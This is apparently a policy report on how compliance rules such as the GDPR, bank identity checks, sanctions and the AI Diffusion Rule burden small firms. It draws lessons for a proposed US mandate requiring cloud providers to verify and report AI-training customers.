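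Parliament approved the regulation by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese* reported on November 24, 2026. Firms in the new category would not have to keep the records unless their processing could pose a high risk to people's rights. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) says the change was not yet law in late November because the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still had to adopt it formally. The regulation will take effect 20 days after publication.

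The Commission estimated that its original limits would cover almost 38,000 companies and expected savings of €380 million a year. Even if all of that went to those companies, they would save an average of about €10,000 each per year. The savings also include relief from rules on batteries and capital markets, so the part due to the GDPR must be smaller. The full €380 million is about 2% of the GDPR's yearly variable costs, which Demirer and colleagues estimated at €18.1 billion. The GDPR's duties other than record-keeping remain.

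A separate package, the Digital Omnibus, would change more of the GDPR. It also covers website cookies and the EU's AI law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and promised savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and chose to keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They still have to settle the final text with Parliament.

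Both packages come more than seven years after the GDPR took effect. They could lower costs for the smaller firms that remain, but they can't help any that have already closed because of those costs.

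## Compliance costs at small and large banks

American banks have run customer identification programs since 2003, and Commerce borrowed both the idea and the name for its 2024 proposal. Even a credit union with seven employees has to follow these rules, so banking is a good test of whether such duties cost small firms proportionally more. The rules are also old enough to check whether small firms disappeared afterward.

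Besides checking identities, banks must follow Bank Secrecy Act rules that require them to watch for suspicious transactions, report those and large cash deposits, train their staff, and have someone independent test the whole program. A bank's total compliance bill is therefore a poor estimate of what a cloud provider would pay, and the separate cost items are more useful.

### Anti-money-laundering costs at 11 banks

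The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, collected detailed costs for 2018 from 11 banks and credit unions. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) put their direct costs, meaning staff time, software and outside services, at between $14,000 and $21 million a year:

| | Smallest banks | Largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Total direct cost | $14,000 and $16,000 | $15 million and $21 million |
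| Share of operating expenses | about 2% (average of three) | about 0.6% (average of three) |
| Checking one new customer | $7 and $8 | $6 and $44 |

Compliance costs were a little over three times as high at the small banks as at the large ones, relative to operating expenses. GAO chose the 11 banks to differ in size and type, so they don't represent the whole industry, and a few unusual banks could change the ratio considerably.

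The cost of checking a new customer didn't fall with bank size. It averaged $15 and ranged from $5 to $44, with the largest bank the highest. Staff needed about 30 minutes for a personal account and more than an hour for a business account, which often required identifying the owners. The Commerce Department's estimate of $39 for a cloud customer is within this range, while the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's minimum of $500 is more than 11 times the highest bank figure.

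Even set-up costs, which should be the clearest example of a fixed cost, varied with size. In 2018 banks had to start identifying the owners of business customers. The largest bank spent about $3.7 million preparing and opened more than 36,000 business accounts that year, or about $100 per account. One small credit union spent less than $100 and opened a single business account. The large bank had to train about 4,000 people and change its computer systems, while the credit union only had to update its policies and train a few employees.

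Small banks' disadvantage comes mostly from duties other than checking customers, if two of GAO's banks are typical. Customer checks, including continuing reviews of existing customers, cost one small credit union about $2,600, less than a fifth of its total compliance costs. They cost the largest bank about $12 million, more than half of its total. Since the table puts total compliance costs at 2% and 0.6% of operating expenses, customer checks came to about a third of 1% of operating expenses at both. This rough calculation leaves out software, and the other very large bank, which paid only $6 per new customer, probably had a lower share. But it suggests that a rule limited to identity checks would favor large firms less than the full set of banking rules does.

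Some of the other duties were expensive because small banks did them by hand. In 2018 the Treasury sent banks 28 lists of suspects to look for in their records. The smallest credit union searched for each name separately, which took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours over the year. These searches accounted for almost a third of its compliance cost. The other ten banks used software and mostly needed an hour or less per list.

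### What community banks report

Larger samples confirm that small banks pay proportionally more for compliance, although these samples cover all banking regulation and rely on bankers' own estimates. Most of the samples come from an annual survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators.

*Scale Matters*, by Dahl, Meyer and Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses the survey's figures for 2014. Staff accounted for more than 60% of compliance costs in every size group. At the smallest banks, compliance staff alone took up 5.3% of noninterest expenses (roughly, the costs of running a bank apart from the interest it pays). This share fell with bank size.

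A follow-up study by the St. Louis Fed covered more than 1,000 banks from 2014 to 2016. Total compliance costs were nearly 10% of noninterest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and just over 5% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion, according to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*. Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest* reported that the study also found little connection between banks' compliance spending and their compliance examination results. Some banks may therefore be spending more than they need to.

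The gap in compliance costs between small and large banks persisted from 2015 to 2024. In *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, Siems (2025) compared the smallest quarter of banks in each survey from those years with the largest quarter. Compliance accounted for 11.0% to 15.5% of personnel costs at the smallest banks and 5.6% to 9.6% at the largest. It also accounted for a significantly larger share of data processing, auditing and consulting costs at the smallest banks, but not of legal costs.

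The "largest" banks in these surveys are the top quarter, which in 2024 began at $922 million in assets. That is still a small bank, so the surveys don't show how a community bank compares with JPMorgan. They also measure compliance costs relative to overhead, and the Kansas City Fed found that overhead is highest relative to assets at the smallest banks. The small banks' disadvantage would therefore look larger if compliance costs were measured against assets.

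The most useful additional evidence on identity rules comes from CSBS (2025), which surveyed 268 banks. On average, the banks attributed 25% of their compliance costs to anti-money-laundering rules. Applying that share to the St. Louis Fed's figures gives about 2.5% of noninterest expenses at the smallest banks and 1.3% at the larger ones. The surveys are a decade apart, and the 25% may vary with bank size, but the result for small banks is close to the 2% that GAO found by a different method.

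CSBS has a position in this debate, since its *Too Small to Scale* argues that efforts to fit regulation to bank size may need to be more aggressive. The 268 banks also chose to take part, and those most annoyed by regulation may have been more likely to respond. But annoyance seems to be declining. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), regulation fell from a tie for first among external risks in 2024 to sixth in 2025, and bankers again ranked profit margins on lending and deposit growth highest.

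Two changes in 2026 affect the costs of small and large banks differently. In February the Treasury's financial crimes office stopped requiring banks to identify a business customer's owners every time the customer opens an account, according to WBA (2026), a bankers' association. This reduces the cost per account but does little about fixed costs, so most of the savings should go to banks that open thousands of business accounts. In September regulators allowed more community banks to go 18 months between examinations, which include a review of money-laundering controls. This reduces a fixed cost, but regulators expect at most 188 more banks to qualify, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). The FDIC (2026), which insures deposits, counts 4,278 insured banks and savings institutions in the country.

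### Why mid-sized firms can pay the most

Outside banking, the smallest firms don't seem to have the heaviest burden. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of American firms' payroll goes to compliance work. They combined records of the occupations at each workplace with information on the tasks those occupations involve. If a tenth of an accountant's work is compliance, for example, a tenth of the accountant's pay counts as a compliance cost. This avoids asking managers, who may exaggerate the cost.

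Compliance accounted for between 1.34% and 3.33% of the average firm's wage bill from 2002 to 2014. The share rises with firm size, peaks at around 500 employees, and then falls. Trebbi and Zhang reported in the published version of their paper that the share at the peak is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms.

Economies of scale can explain the fall after the peak but not the rise before it. The rise may occur because small firms are exempt from some rules or inspected less. Small firms may also hire outside lawyers and accountants, whom the measure leaves out. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers replied that outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys. Those averages may not hold for small firms. All but the two largest of GAO's 11 banks paid outside auditors to test their programs,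 and testing made up 9% of the average bank's costs.

Compliance costs at the banks GAO studied don't follow the rising part of the curve. The three smallest banks each trained fewer than 30 employees in the rules and spent about 2% of operating expenses on compliance. A bank that trained 506 employees, which is where the curve peaks for other industries, spent less than 1%. The Bank Secrecy Act is probably the reason, since it requires even the smallest bank to have written controls, training, independent testing and a responsible officer.

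Commerce rejected an exclusion for small firms in 2024, so its proposed compute reporting mandate would probably produce costs like those in banking, with the smallest providers paying the most relative to their size. If Commerce added an exemption, the heaviest burden would shift to providers just too large to qualify, possibly including many neoclouds.

### Costs inferred from what banks do

Bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to overstate their compliance costs. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) therefore estimates those costs from banks' behavior. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposes extra duties on banks above certain sizes, such as $10 billion in assets. If those duties are expensive, some banks will stop growing just below the threshold, and the paper uses the number that do so to estimate the cost.

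In an invented example, a bank earns 1% a year on its assets and would naturally grow to $10.5 billion, but extra duties start at $10 billion. If it stops just below $10 billion, it gives up about $5 million in annual profit, so it must expect the duties to cost at least that much. If a similar bank that would naturally reach $12 billion grows to that size anyway, the duties must cost it less than $20 million a year. Alvero and colleagues modeled this choice to estimate the costs from how many banks bunched below the thresholds. They concluded that the costs were substantial, but significantly lower than banks reported.

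The estimate concerns Dodd–Frank, and the same method wouldn't work for identification programs because they have no size threshold. The finding is still a good reason to discount survey answers, including those that cloud companies gave Commerce. Bankers may count work they would do anyway, such as checking identities to avoid losing money to fraud. But they can also overlook some costs. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Utah told CSBS that it is hard to track the time customer service staff spend making sure identity forms are accurate.

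If all bankers inflated their answers by the same proportion, the ratio between small and large banks would still be right. The comparison would be wrong only if small banks exaggerated by a larger proportion, and no study cited here tests whether they do.

### The decline in the number of banks

Small banks have been disappearing for decades. The United States had roughly 14,000 commercial banks in 1984 and about 7,800 in 2003, when identification programs began. Siems gives figures of 5,338 for 2015 and 3,914 for 2024. The number fell by about 3% a year both before the programs began and from 2003 to 2015, then by 3.4% a year until 2024.

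The pace of the decline barely changed after 2003, when it should have sped up if identity checks had been driving many small banks out. That doesn't rule out an effect, because an earlier cause could have faded just as compliance costs began to matter. In the 1990s, for instance, Congress let banks open branches across state lines, which set off many mergers. The raw count also falls when a company merges two banks it already owns. The Richmond Fed avoids this problem by counting all the banks under one holding company as one.

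A more direct test is how small banks' finances changed after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which required the identification programs. Siems describes a 2016 study by Cyree, who followed bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014. Cyree found only modest cost increases after the PATRIOT Act, whereas after Dodd–Frank small banks hired more staff, paid more in salaries and earned less on their assets. The PATRIOT Act also imposed other duties, so the identification programs alone probably raised costs even less. This is the best evidence here that a duty to identify customers can raise costs without forcing many firms to close.

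The number of banks can also fall because fewer new ones open. More than 2,000 banks opened from 1990 to 2008, over 100 a year, but only seven opened from 2009 to 2013, according to an abstract reprinted by the research blog beSpacific. Many in the industry blamed regulation. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) tests this explanation with a model of when opening a bank is profitable, using data from 1976 to 2013. It estimates that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

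Banks earn much of their income from the difference between the rates they charge on loans and the rates they pay on deposits. When the Federal Reserve held its main rate near zero, loan rates fell, but deposit rates had little room to fall. A new bank could therefore expect a thin margin even if its regulatory paperwork was simple.

The other quarter isn't an estimate of regulation's effect, which Adams and Gramlich said was difficult to quantify. Regulation may matter more when profits are already low, since a fixed cost that a profitable bank could absorb might stop a weaker one from opening. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 without a return to a hundred new banks a year, so Adams and Gramlich's explanation may fit the years after the crisis better than the present. Identification programs probably didn't cause the collapse, because they had already been in force for five years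 when it began.

Bankers say that compliance affects their decisions to sell. Banking Exchange reported that in the St. Louis Fed's follow-up study, 85% said regulatory costs were important when they considered an acquisition offer. In CSBS's 2025 survey, 12% of banks (about 33 of 268) had seriously considered an offer in the past year, and their main reason was that they couldn't achieve economies of scale. The cost of regulation was a separate option and ranked lower. But that ranking comes from a small number of banks, and the two reasons overlap because compliance gets cheaper with scale.

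### Buying compliance from specialists

A small firm can avoid much of a fixed cost by paying a company that has already incurred it. An identity-checking company builds one system, spreads the expense over all its clients, and charges each client by the check. If p is its price per check, F is the yearly cost of running a system in-house, and v is the in-house cost of each check, buying is cheaper as long as:

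**number of checks < F ÷ (p − v)**

Suppose an in-house system costs $400,000 a year plus 50 cents per check, and an outside specialist charges $2 per check. The specialist is cheaper for companies that run fewer than about 267,000 checks a year. A host with 5,000 new customers a year would pay the specialist $10,000 instead of spending $402,500 on its own system. A hyperscaler with millions of new accounts would build its own system and still pay less per check than the small host. But its advantage would be less than $1.50 per check, compared with about $80 if the small host also had to build its own.

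Small banks already buy software and advice to help them comply with regulations. One small credit union in GAO's study paid about $1,000 a year for software to verify new customers, and a small community bank paid $7,200 for software that flags suspicious activity. A larger community bank paid about $3,750 a year for access to a consultant who could answer questions.

Outside auditors evidently charged less for smaller jobs. The nine smaller banks paid them about $14,000 each on average, but auditing never exceeded 18% of any bank's compliance costs, so the two smallest can't have paid more than about $3,000. The two largest banks spent around $400,000 and $600,000 on their own audit teams.

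However, outsourcing has not closed the gap between small and large banks. Staff still account for most compliance costs. Someone at the bank has to read new rules, choose the supplier, decide about unusual customers and answer examiners. Small banks also spend heavily on compliance advice. ICBA, a trade group for community banks, reports in *CSBS* (2025), its summary of the ten-year survey data, that compliance accounted for 50% to 64% of consulting costs at the smallest banks and 19% to 30% at the largest.

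Small firms can also share these services, for example by jointly employing a compliance officer. Each firm then pays part of a fixed cost rather than a price per customer. Five hosts that equally shared a $100,000 specialist would each pay $20,000, however many customers they signed up.

### Whether small clouds could do the same

A small host should be able to buy the checks easily, but connecting them to its sign-up page may be harder. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that this work would cost more than $1 million, or about $133,000 a year over ten years. For the host with 5,000 new customers, that would raise the cost per customer from $2 to almost $29 and eliminate most of the benefit of outsourcing.

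The connection could cost less if hosts didn't each build their own. Some banks in GAO's study could upload the Treasury's lists of suspects into the software they already used to process deposits and loans. The companies that sell billing software to small hosts could likewise build an identity check once and offer it to all of them. Whether they did so would probably affect small hosts' costs more than the price of each check would.

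Cloud providers meet almost all their customers online, which would make verifying them harder than it is for small banks. Five of the 11 banks in GAO's study had no online banking or didn't let customers open accounts online, partly to avoid the extra compliance work. Bank customers are also mostly local, while the Commerce proposal would require verification only of foreigners, whose documents come from many countries. The $15 average is therefore probably too low for a foreign cloud customer if employees do the checking, though an automated service could be much cheaper.

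A host would also remain responsible for its supplier's mistakes. The supplier might agree to cover a fine, but a small host has little power to negotiate such terms.

Reports on AI training would be the hardest part to outsource, because someone has to decide which customers to report. GAO found that completing and filing reports made up about 7% of what banks spent on handling suspicious activity, while monitoring and investigation made up 83%. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. A neocloud with five large customers could ask each of them what it was training. A provider with thousands of AI customers would need to sort through them first, and an outside company could do that only if the provider let it see how customers used their machines.

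## Sanctions and the customers that platforms cut off

The banks' cost figures leave out the customers that the banks turned away. A firm can avoid both the cost of a check and the risk of a fine by refusing the customer, so foreigners can lose service even when a rule's paperwork is cheap. Technology companies have been refusing customers for these reasons under sanctions for years.

Because sanctions are mostly bans, the useful evidence for compute mandates is what companies refused to do when the law allowed it.

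### When refusing a whole country pays

A provider has a financial reason to serve a country only if:

**expected profit > cost of checking + expected penalty**

The expected penalty is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. In the invented example below, a minority of people in a country are under sanctions. Each customer pays $120 a year, and the provider keeps $24 of that as profit. A fine costs $250,000, the fixed maximum in the 2024 Commerce proposal. The small host has a one-in-50 chance of a fine each year. The large provider has 100 times as many customers, so it would average two fines a year.

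| | Small host | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the country | 500 | 50,000 |
| Profit before compliance | $12,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Automated checks at $2 each | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Legal advice about the country | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected penalty | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| **What remains** | **−$2,000** | **$592,000** |

The small host should refuse everyone in the country, including customers it could lawfully serve, because blocking the country's internet addresses costs it almost nothing.

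The result depends heavily on the size of the fine. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay the US Treasury about $3 million over 1,339 apparent sanctions violations, or roughly $2,200 each. If the small host expected a fine of about $2,200, its expected penalty would be about $45 and it would make nearly $3,000 a year by staying. But a small firm can't count on such leniency, and it would have to pay lawyers even if the fine were small.

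### GitHub, Slack and Adobe

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019. US sanctions prohibited most services to people there, with exceptions for some personal communication online. GitHub therefore kept public code available but closed private storage and paid services. Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, said the company had gone to "great lengths to do no more than what is required by the law", according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019).

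That seems mostly fair, although GitHub's methods could restrict the wrong people. It uses data such as internet addresses and payment history to infer users' locations, so travel can affect an account. GitHub also concluded that the law didn't let restricted users download their own private code, so a developer could lose years of work without warning.

The Treasury later licensed GitHub to offer free and paid services to individuals and organizations in Iran, as GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021). Service in Crimea remains limited. A license for one firm doesn't oblige its suppliers to take the same risk, and GitHub warns that its outside payment processors may still refuse Iranian payments.

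Slack, which sells workplace messaging, went further beyond what the law required. In December 2018 it closed accounts that it had linked to embargoed countries through IP addresses. The law restricted service to people in those countries, but some of the users lived in places such as Canada and had only visited Iran. Slack apologized, restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake, and said it would block access from embargoed countries instead of closing the accounts of people who had visited them.

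Adobe misjudged the scope of the law. A US order of August 2019 froze the property of Venezuela's government and prohibited dealings with it, but didn't ban trade with ordinary Venezuelans. In October Adobe nevertheless announced that it would close every account in the country, and at first it refused refunds. Within days it agreed to give them, and before the end of the month it said it had obtained a US license to keep serving Venezuela, though it probably had never needed one to serve ordinary customers such as freelance designers.

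### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch lender with about 23,000 private account holders and a Russian parent, Alfa Bank. The United States put both on its sanctions list on April 6, 2022. The American sanctions came with a 30-day transition period, according to *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank.

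Microsoft shut down the bank's systems eight days before the bank went bankrupt on April 22, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, an account by the Dutch law firm VBK. The bankruptcy trustees argued that Microsoft could have waited until early May, Computable reported. But a transition period allows a company to wind down its business with a customer and doesn't require it to keep serving that customer until the last day. Microsoft acted sooner than it had to, though it would have had to stop ordinary service soon anyway.

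Microsoft's refusal after the bankruptcy is harder to defend. The trustees needed the bank's emails and records and had set up a foundation outside the sanctioned group to receive them. Amazon, which had also given notice that it would withdraw its services, agreed to this arrangement and prepared to release 44 terabytes of data. Microsoft told the trustees to ask for an exemption, which their lawyer expected to take at least six months.

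On May 3 an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft to provide access within 48 hours or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million. Wessels (2023), in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, explained that the judge found it implausible that access would violate the sanctions. Two days later the US Treasury issued OFAC's *General License No. 32* (2022), which allowed dealings needed to wind down business with the bank until July 12. (OFAC is the Treasury office that administers sanctions.)

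VBK suggested that Microsoft may have deliberately waited for a court order so that it could justify itself to the authorities. If so, the delay greatly harmed the trustees but had little effect on Microsoft.

The cloud cutoff was only one cause of the bank's collapse. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reported that other banks also refused its payments, and that a supplier withdrew its connection to a European payment system. Within a month, the deposit guarantee had paid depositors 95% of the guaranteed total, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024).

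### Nayara Energy

The EU put Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on its sanctions list on July 18, 2025, mainly because Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, messaging and cloud access a few days later. No American or Indian law required the suspension, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). European law may have applied if a European part of Microsoft helped deliver the service, so the suspension may have been necessary.

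Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service by July 30, before any ruling. The judge let Nayara withdraw the case, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, though Nayara described the outcome as a victory. Microsoft said it was still talking to the EU about keeping the service running, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). Nayara was still under EU sanctions, so Microsoft must have decided that it had more freedom to serve Nayara than it had first assumed.

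During the suspension, Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* noted that Rediff couldn't recover the messages stored on Microsoft's cloud. This is a documented case of a customer moving to a local rival, but Nayara moved after Microsoft had already cut it off.

The German software company SAP also suspended its services to Nayara, and kept them suspended for much longer. Its lawyer told the Delhi court that staff could go to jail in Germany if the company resumed support, according to Outlook Business' *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*. The court at first declined to intervene. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore the service,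 finding that the suspension appeared to breach its contract. Refusing a customer can therefore carry a penalty too, especially if the customer already has a contract that a court is willing to enforce, which a new applicant does not.

The dispute may also lead to new rules in India. *The Nayara Problem*, a newsletter (readprecedent, 2026), reported that the Finance Ministry had proposed a law to block foreign sanctions and a requirement that critical industries use Indian-built clouds. Neither was in force in April 2026. India would be retaliating against service cutoffs, which governments are likely to resent far more than identity checks. European officials had a similar worry about cutoffs after the International Criminal Court's dealings with Microsoft.

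### How many websites block whole countries

Individual cases attract attention because they are unusual, so researchers have also tried to measure how common such blocking is. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) tested 8,003 popular websites from 177 countries. They sent requests through home computers because websites often treat data-center traffic as suspicious. They looked for pages on which a hosting company or content delivery network explicitly refused visitors because of their location, and repeated each test at least 20 times to rule out temporary faults.

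They found 100 sites that blocked at least one country. The typical country lost access to three sites, but the numbers were much higher for four countries:

| Country | Popular sites blocking it |
|---|---|
| Syria | 71 |
| Iran | 67 |
| Sudan | 66 |
| Cuba | 66 |
| China | 11 |
| Nigeria | 11 |
| Russia | 10 |

The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Sudan in October 2017, though it kept some export controls. Websites still blocked Sudan about as often as Cuba, which remained under a full embargo. Some companies may have seen no profit in returning, and others may never have updated their lists of blocked countries.

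Google's policy accounts for many of these blocks. Of the 100 sites, 44 ran on its App Engine hosting service, which blocked embargoed countries from every site it hosted. Among sites on Cloudflare, where each customer decides whether to block a country, only 3.1% blocked any. A cautious cloud provider can thus cut off people whom its customers would be willing to serve.

Cloudflare also gave the researchers its own records, which suggest that large and small customers block countries for different reasons. The table shows the share of each group's websites that blocked a country in July 2018:

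| Country | Large corporate accounts | Free accounts |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 16.5% | 0.10% |
| Iran | 15.6% | 0.09% |
| Syria | 13.7% | 0.02% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 0.19% |
| China | 3.1% | 0.20% |

Hardly anyone in North Korea can reach the open internet, so corporate customers must have blocked it mainly because of sanctions. Free users more often blocked Russia and China, probably to stop attacks and spam. Cloudflare had mistakenly let free users block countries for only about three months, so their totals would probably have grown with more time. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that small firms always overcomply most, which would require them to know about the legal risk.

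The most detailed newer study, *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024), tested 6,396 working websites from a home connection in Cuba in May 2023 and found that 546 of them, or 8.5%, blocked it. The 2018 study had found under 1%, but most of the difference probably comes from the method. Ablove and colleagues also counted general "access denied" pages and connections that failed without any message. Some of those sites may have been blocking suspicious traffic, or all of Latin America. Only about 31% of the 546 sites mentioned complying with sanctions anywhere.

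Some sites block countries that are under no embargo. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) found two, including the American retailer Williams-Sonoma, that blocked every African location in the test and none elsewhere. After the GDPR took effect, several American news sites blocked all of Europe, and *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) found services that made it easy for other sites to do the same. These European blocks are the closest parallel to a compute mandate, because the GDPR imposed duties and fines but didn't forbid anyone to serve Europeans. Some publishers with few European readers decided that serving them wasn't worth the trouble.

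### Whether permission brought providers back

The US Treasury can permit business that sanctions would otherwise forbid. It gives a specific license to one applicant, while anyone who meets the conditions of a general license can use it without applying. For Iran, it issued a general license for personal communication services in 2013 and widened it in 2014. During the protests there in September 2022, it issued a broader version, General License D-2, which added services such as video calls and online learning, and the cloud services that support them.

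The results seem to have been modest. Despite the 2014 version, Iran was still among the most blocked countries in McDonald and colleagues' 2018 tests. GitHub restricted its Iranian users under that version and restored full service only after getting its own license. GitHub (2022) welcomed D-2 but pointed out that its service had already been fully available in Iran since 2021. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 tests in Iran since D-2, so other providers may have returned without researchers noticing.

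Cuba offers a better test, because the general license for internet communication there dates from 2010. Thirteen years later, hundreds of sites still blocked the country. Ablove and colleagues found a free version at 44% of the blocking sites in categories that the US government had promoted as open to Cubans, such as education and communication tools. They knew of no case of US authorities punishing a company for offering a free online service in Cuba. Some of these sites may still have had legal reasons to block Cuba, since the license doesn't cover every product.

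The law leaves code-hosting companies considerable discretion. GitHub now offers free and paid services in Cuba, but the same study found that its competitor GitLab blocked the country. GitLab lost its users in embargoed countries when it moved to Google's cloud in 2018, because Google blocked them.

A general license probably has a limited effect because each company must decide whether its service qualifies. That requires a lawyer, and a mistake can still lead to a fine. A specific license removes most of the doubt, but only a company with enough users at stake will spend months applying for one. In the earlier example, a general license lowers the chance of a penalty but does not increase the $12,000 profit.

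### What banks did to whole countries

Banks face the same calculation with larger sums. A bank in a small country usually needs a correspondent, a bank abroad that makes international payments on its behalf. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth from 2011 to 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, even though the value of payments rose. It fell more in countries with weak controls on illicit money.

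Besides fear of penalties, mergers and low profits reduced the number. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury concluded that banks' decisions to drop customers depended mainly on profitability, which was affected by the cost of managing money-laundering risk. It found that the most exposed customers were small money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that sent few payments. All of them bring in little revenue relative to the work of checking them.

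### Cloud customers who are lawful but look risky

Under a compute mandate like the 2024 proposal, a provider could still lawfully serve a customer in Lagos or Almaty. It could be fined for a poor check or a missing report, but it can reduce that risk by checking and reporting properly. Under sanctions, it may be liable even after a careful check if the customer turns out to be on the list. Overcompliance should therefore be less common under a reporting duty, though the GDPR blocks suggest that some would probably remain.

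Small accounts would be the most likely to be cut off, especially if an automated service couldn't read a customer's identity papers and the provider had to check them by hand. For large AI customers, the greater risk is a provider that worries about losing its supply of chips, which could cost it far more than any fine. Such a provider may serve only customers it has already vetted, much as Nvidia has done with a list of approved Asian buyers.

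Refused customers might not go to a foreign competitor. Ablove and colleagues questioned ten Cuban internet users, of whom nine got around the blocks with technical tools and seven knew of no local alternative. The group was tiny and unusually skilled with computers. But if refused cloud customers also got around the blocks, or rented through a friend abroad, the provider would keep the revenue and the government would have a false name in its records.

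Foreign sales can fall because providers refuse customers or because customers go elsewhere. Records of rejected applications would show how much of a fall came from refusals, but the 2024 proposal would not require providers to report how many lawful customers they refuse.

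## AI chip rules, neoclouds and Southeast Asian data centers

Since January 2025 the US government has threatened, directly and through the chipmaker Nvidia, to cut off AI chips in order to influence who can rent computing power abroad. Each time, companies had to identify customers or file reports, but they could also lose the right to buy chips, so only some of the resulting losses are evidence of what reporting costs.

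### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have required a license, with reporting duties attached, to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Exceptions would have depended mostly on where the buyer had its headquarters.

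Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, explained the rule for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could import chips into those countries without a license. Exports to China and other places under a US arms embargo were effectively off limits. In the remaining countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Brazil, large buyers would have competed for a national quota unless they had one of two kinds of approval:

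| | Universal approval | National approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies from the US and the 18 allies | Those companies, and companies from the remaining countries |
| Where it applied | All of the remaining countries | One country per approval |
| Limit on chips | 7% of the company's computing power in any one of those countries, 25% in all of them together | About 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, phased in |
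| Regular reports | Chips held | Chips held and a list of current customers |

Both kinds of approval involved 19 certification and policy requirements, including security rules for staff, shipments and stored AI models. Four government departments had to agree to each approval. Most of the cost would have been fixed, and a company from outside the allied group would have paid parts of it repeatedly. A Malaysian cloud company that wanted to build large sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia would have needed three approvals, while Microsoft would have needed one.

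The percentage limits also favored large companies. Under universal approval, a company with two million chips could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia. A company with 20,000 chips could have put only 1,400 there, fewer than the roughly 1,700 that any buyer could import each year without a license. Universal approval would therefore have been almost no use to a small cloud provider, even an American one.

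The reporting duties were also unequal. The Malaysian cloud would have had to give Washington its customer list, while Microsoft's regular reports would have covered only its chips. Customers who wanted to stay out of American government files would therefore have had a reason to choose the American provider, the opposite of the diversion that critics of compute mandates predict. Very large customers would have had little privacy with any provider, because every provider would have had to make sure nobody was using its biggest clusters to train a leading AI model for China.

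### The charge of regulatory capture

Patel and colleagues called the result "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has steered its regulator, and the advantage these companies had on paper doesn't show that they did so. Officials worried about smuggling had their own reasons to prefer a few large buyers, since three companies are easier to inspect than three hundred. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as an attempt to move chips into "narrow, auditable corridors". A rule written purely for security might therefore have favored the same three companies.

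The rule gave the greatest advantage to companies whose computing power was already concentrated in the United States, and size alone didn't guarantee an advantage. SemiAnalysis calculated that Oracle was far over the limits on computing power abroad and that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have taken it up to them.

Patel and colleagues also expected most of the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, G42 and Nebius, to be "unaffected", since they could keep expanding in allied countries and get licenses elsewhere. If that was right, the rule would have hurt mainly smaller clouds in places like Malaysia and the developers building data centers for them. Companies in much of the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, because they already needed a license for every advanced chip and the rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

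Nobody can check these forecasts against results, because companies never had to comply. In May 2025, just before the main duties were due to begin, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributed the decision partly to protests from industry and allied governments. The Bureau formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, and until then companies couldn't be sure which parts still reflected official policy.

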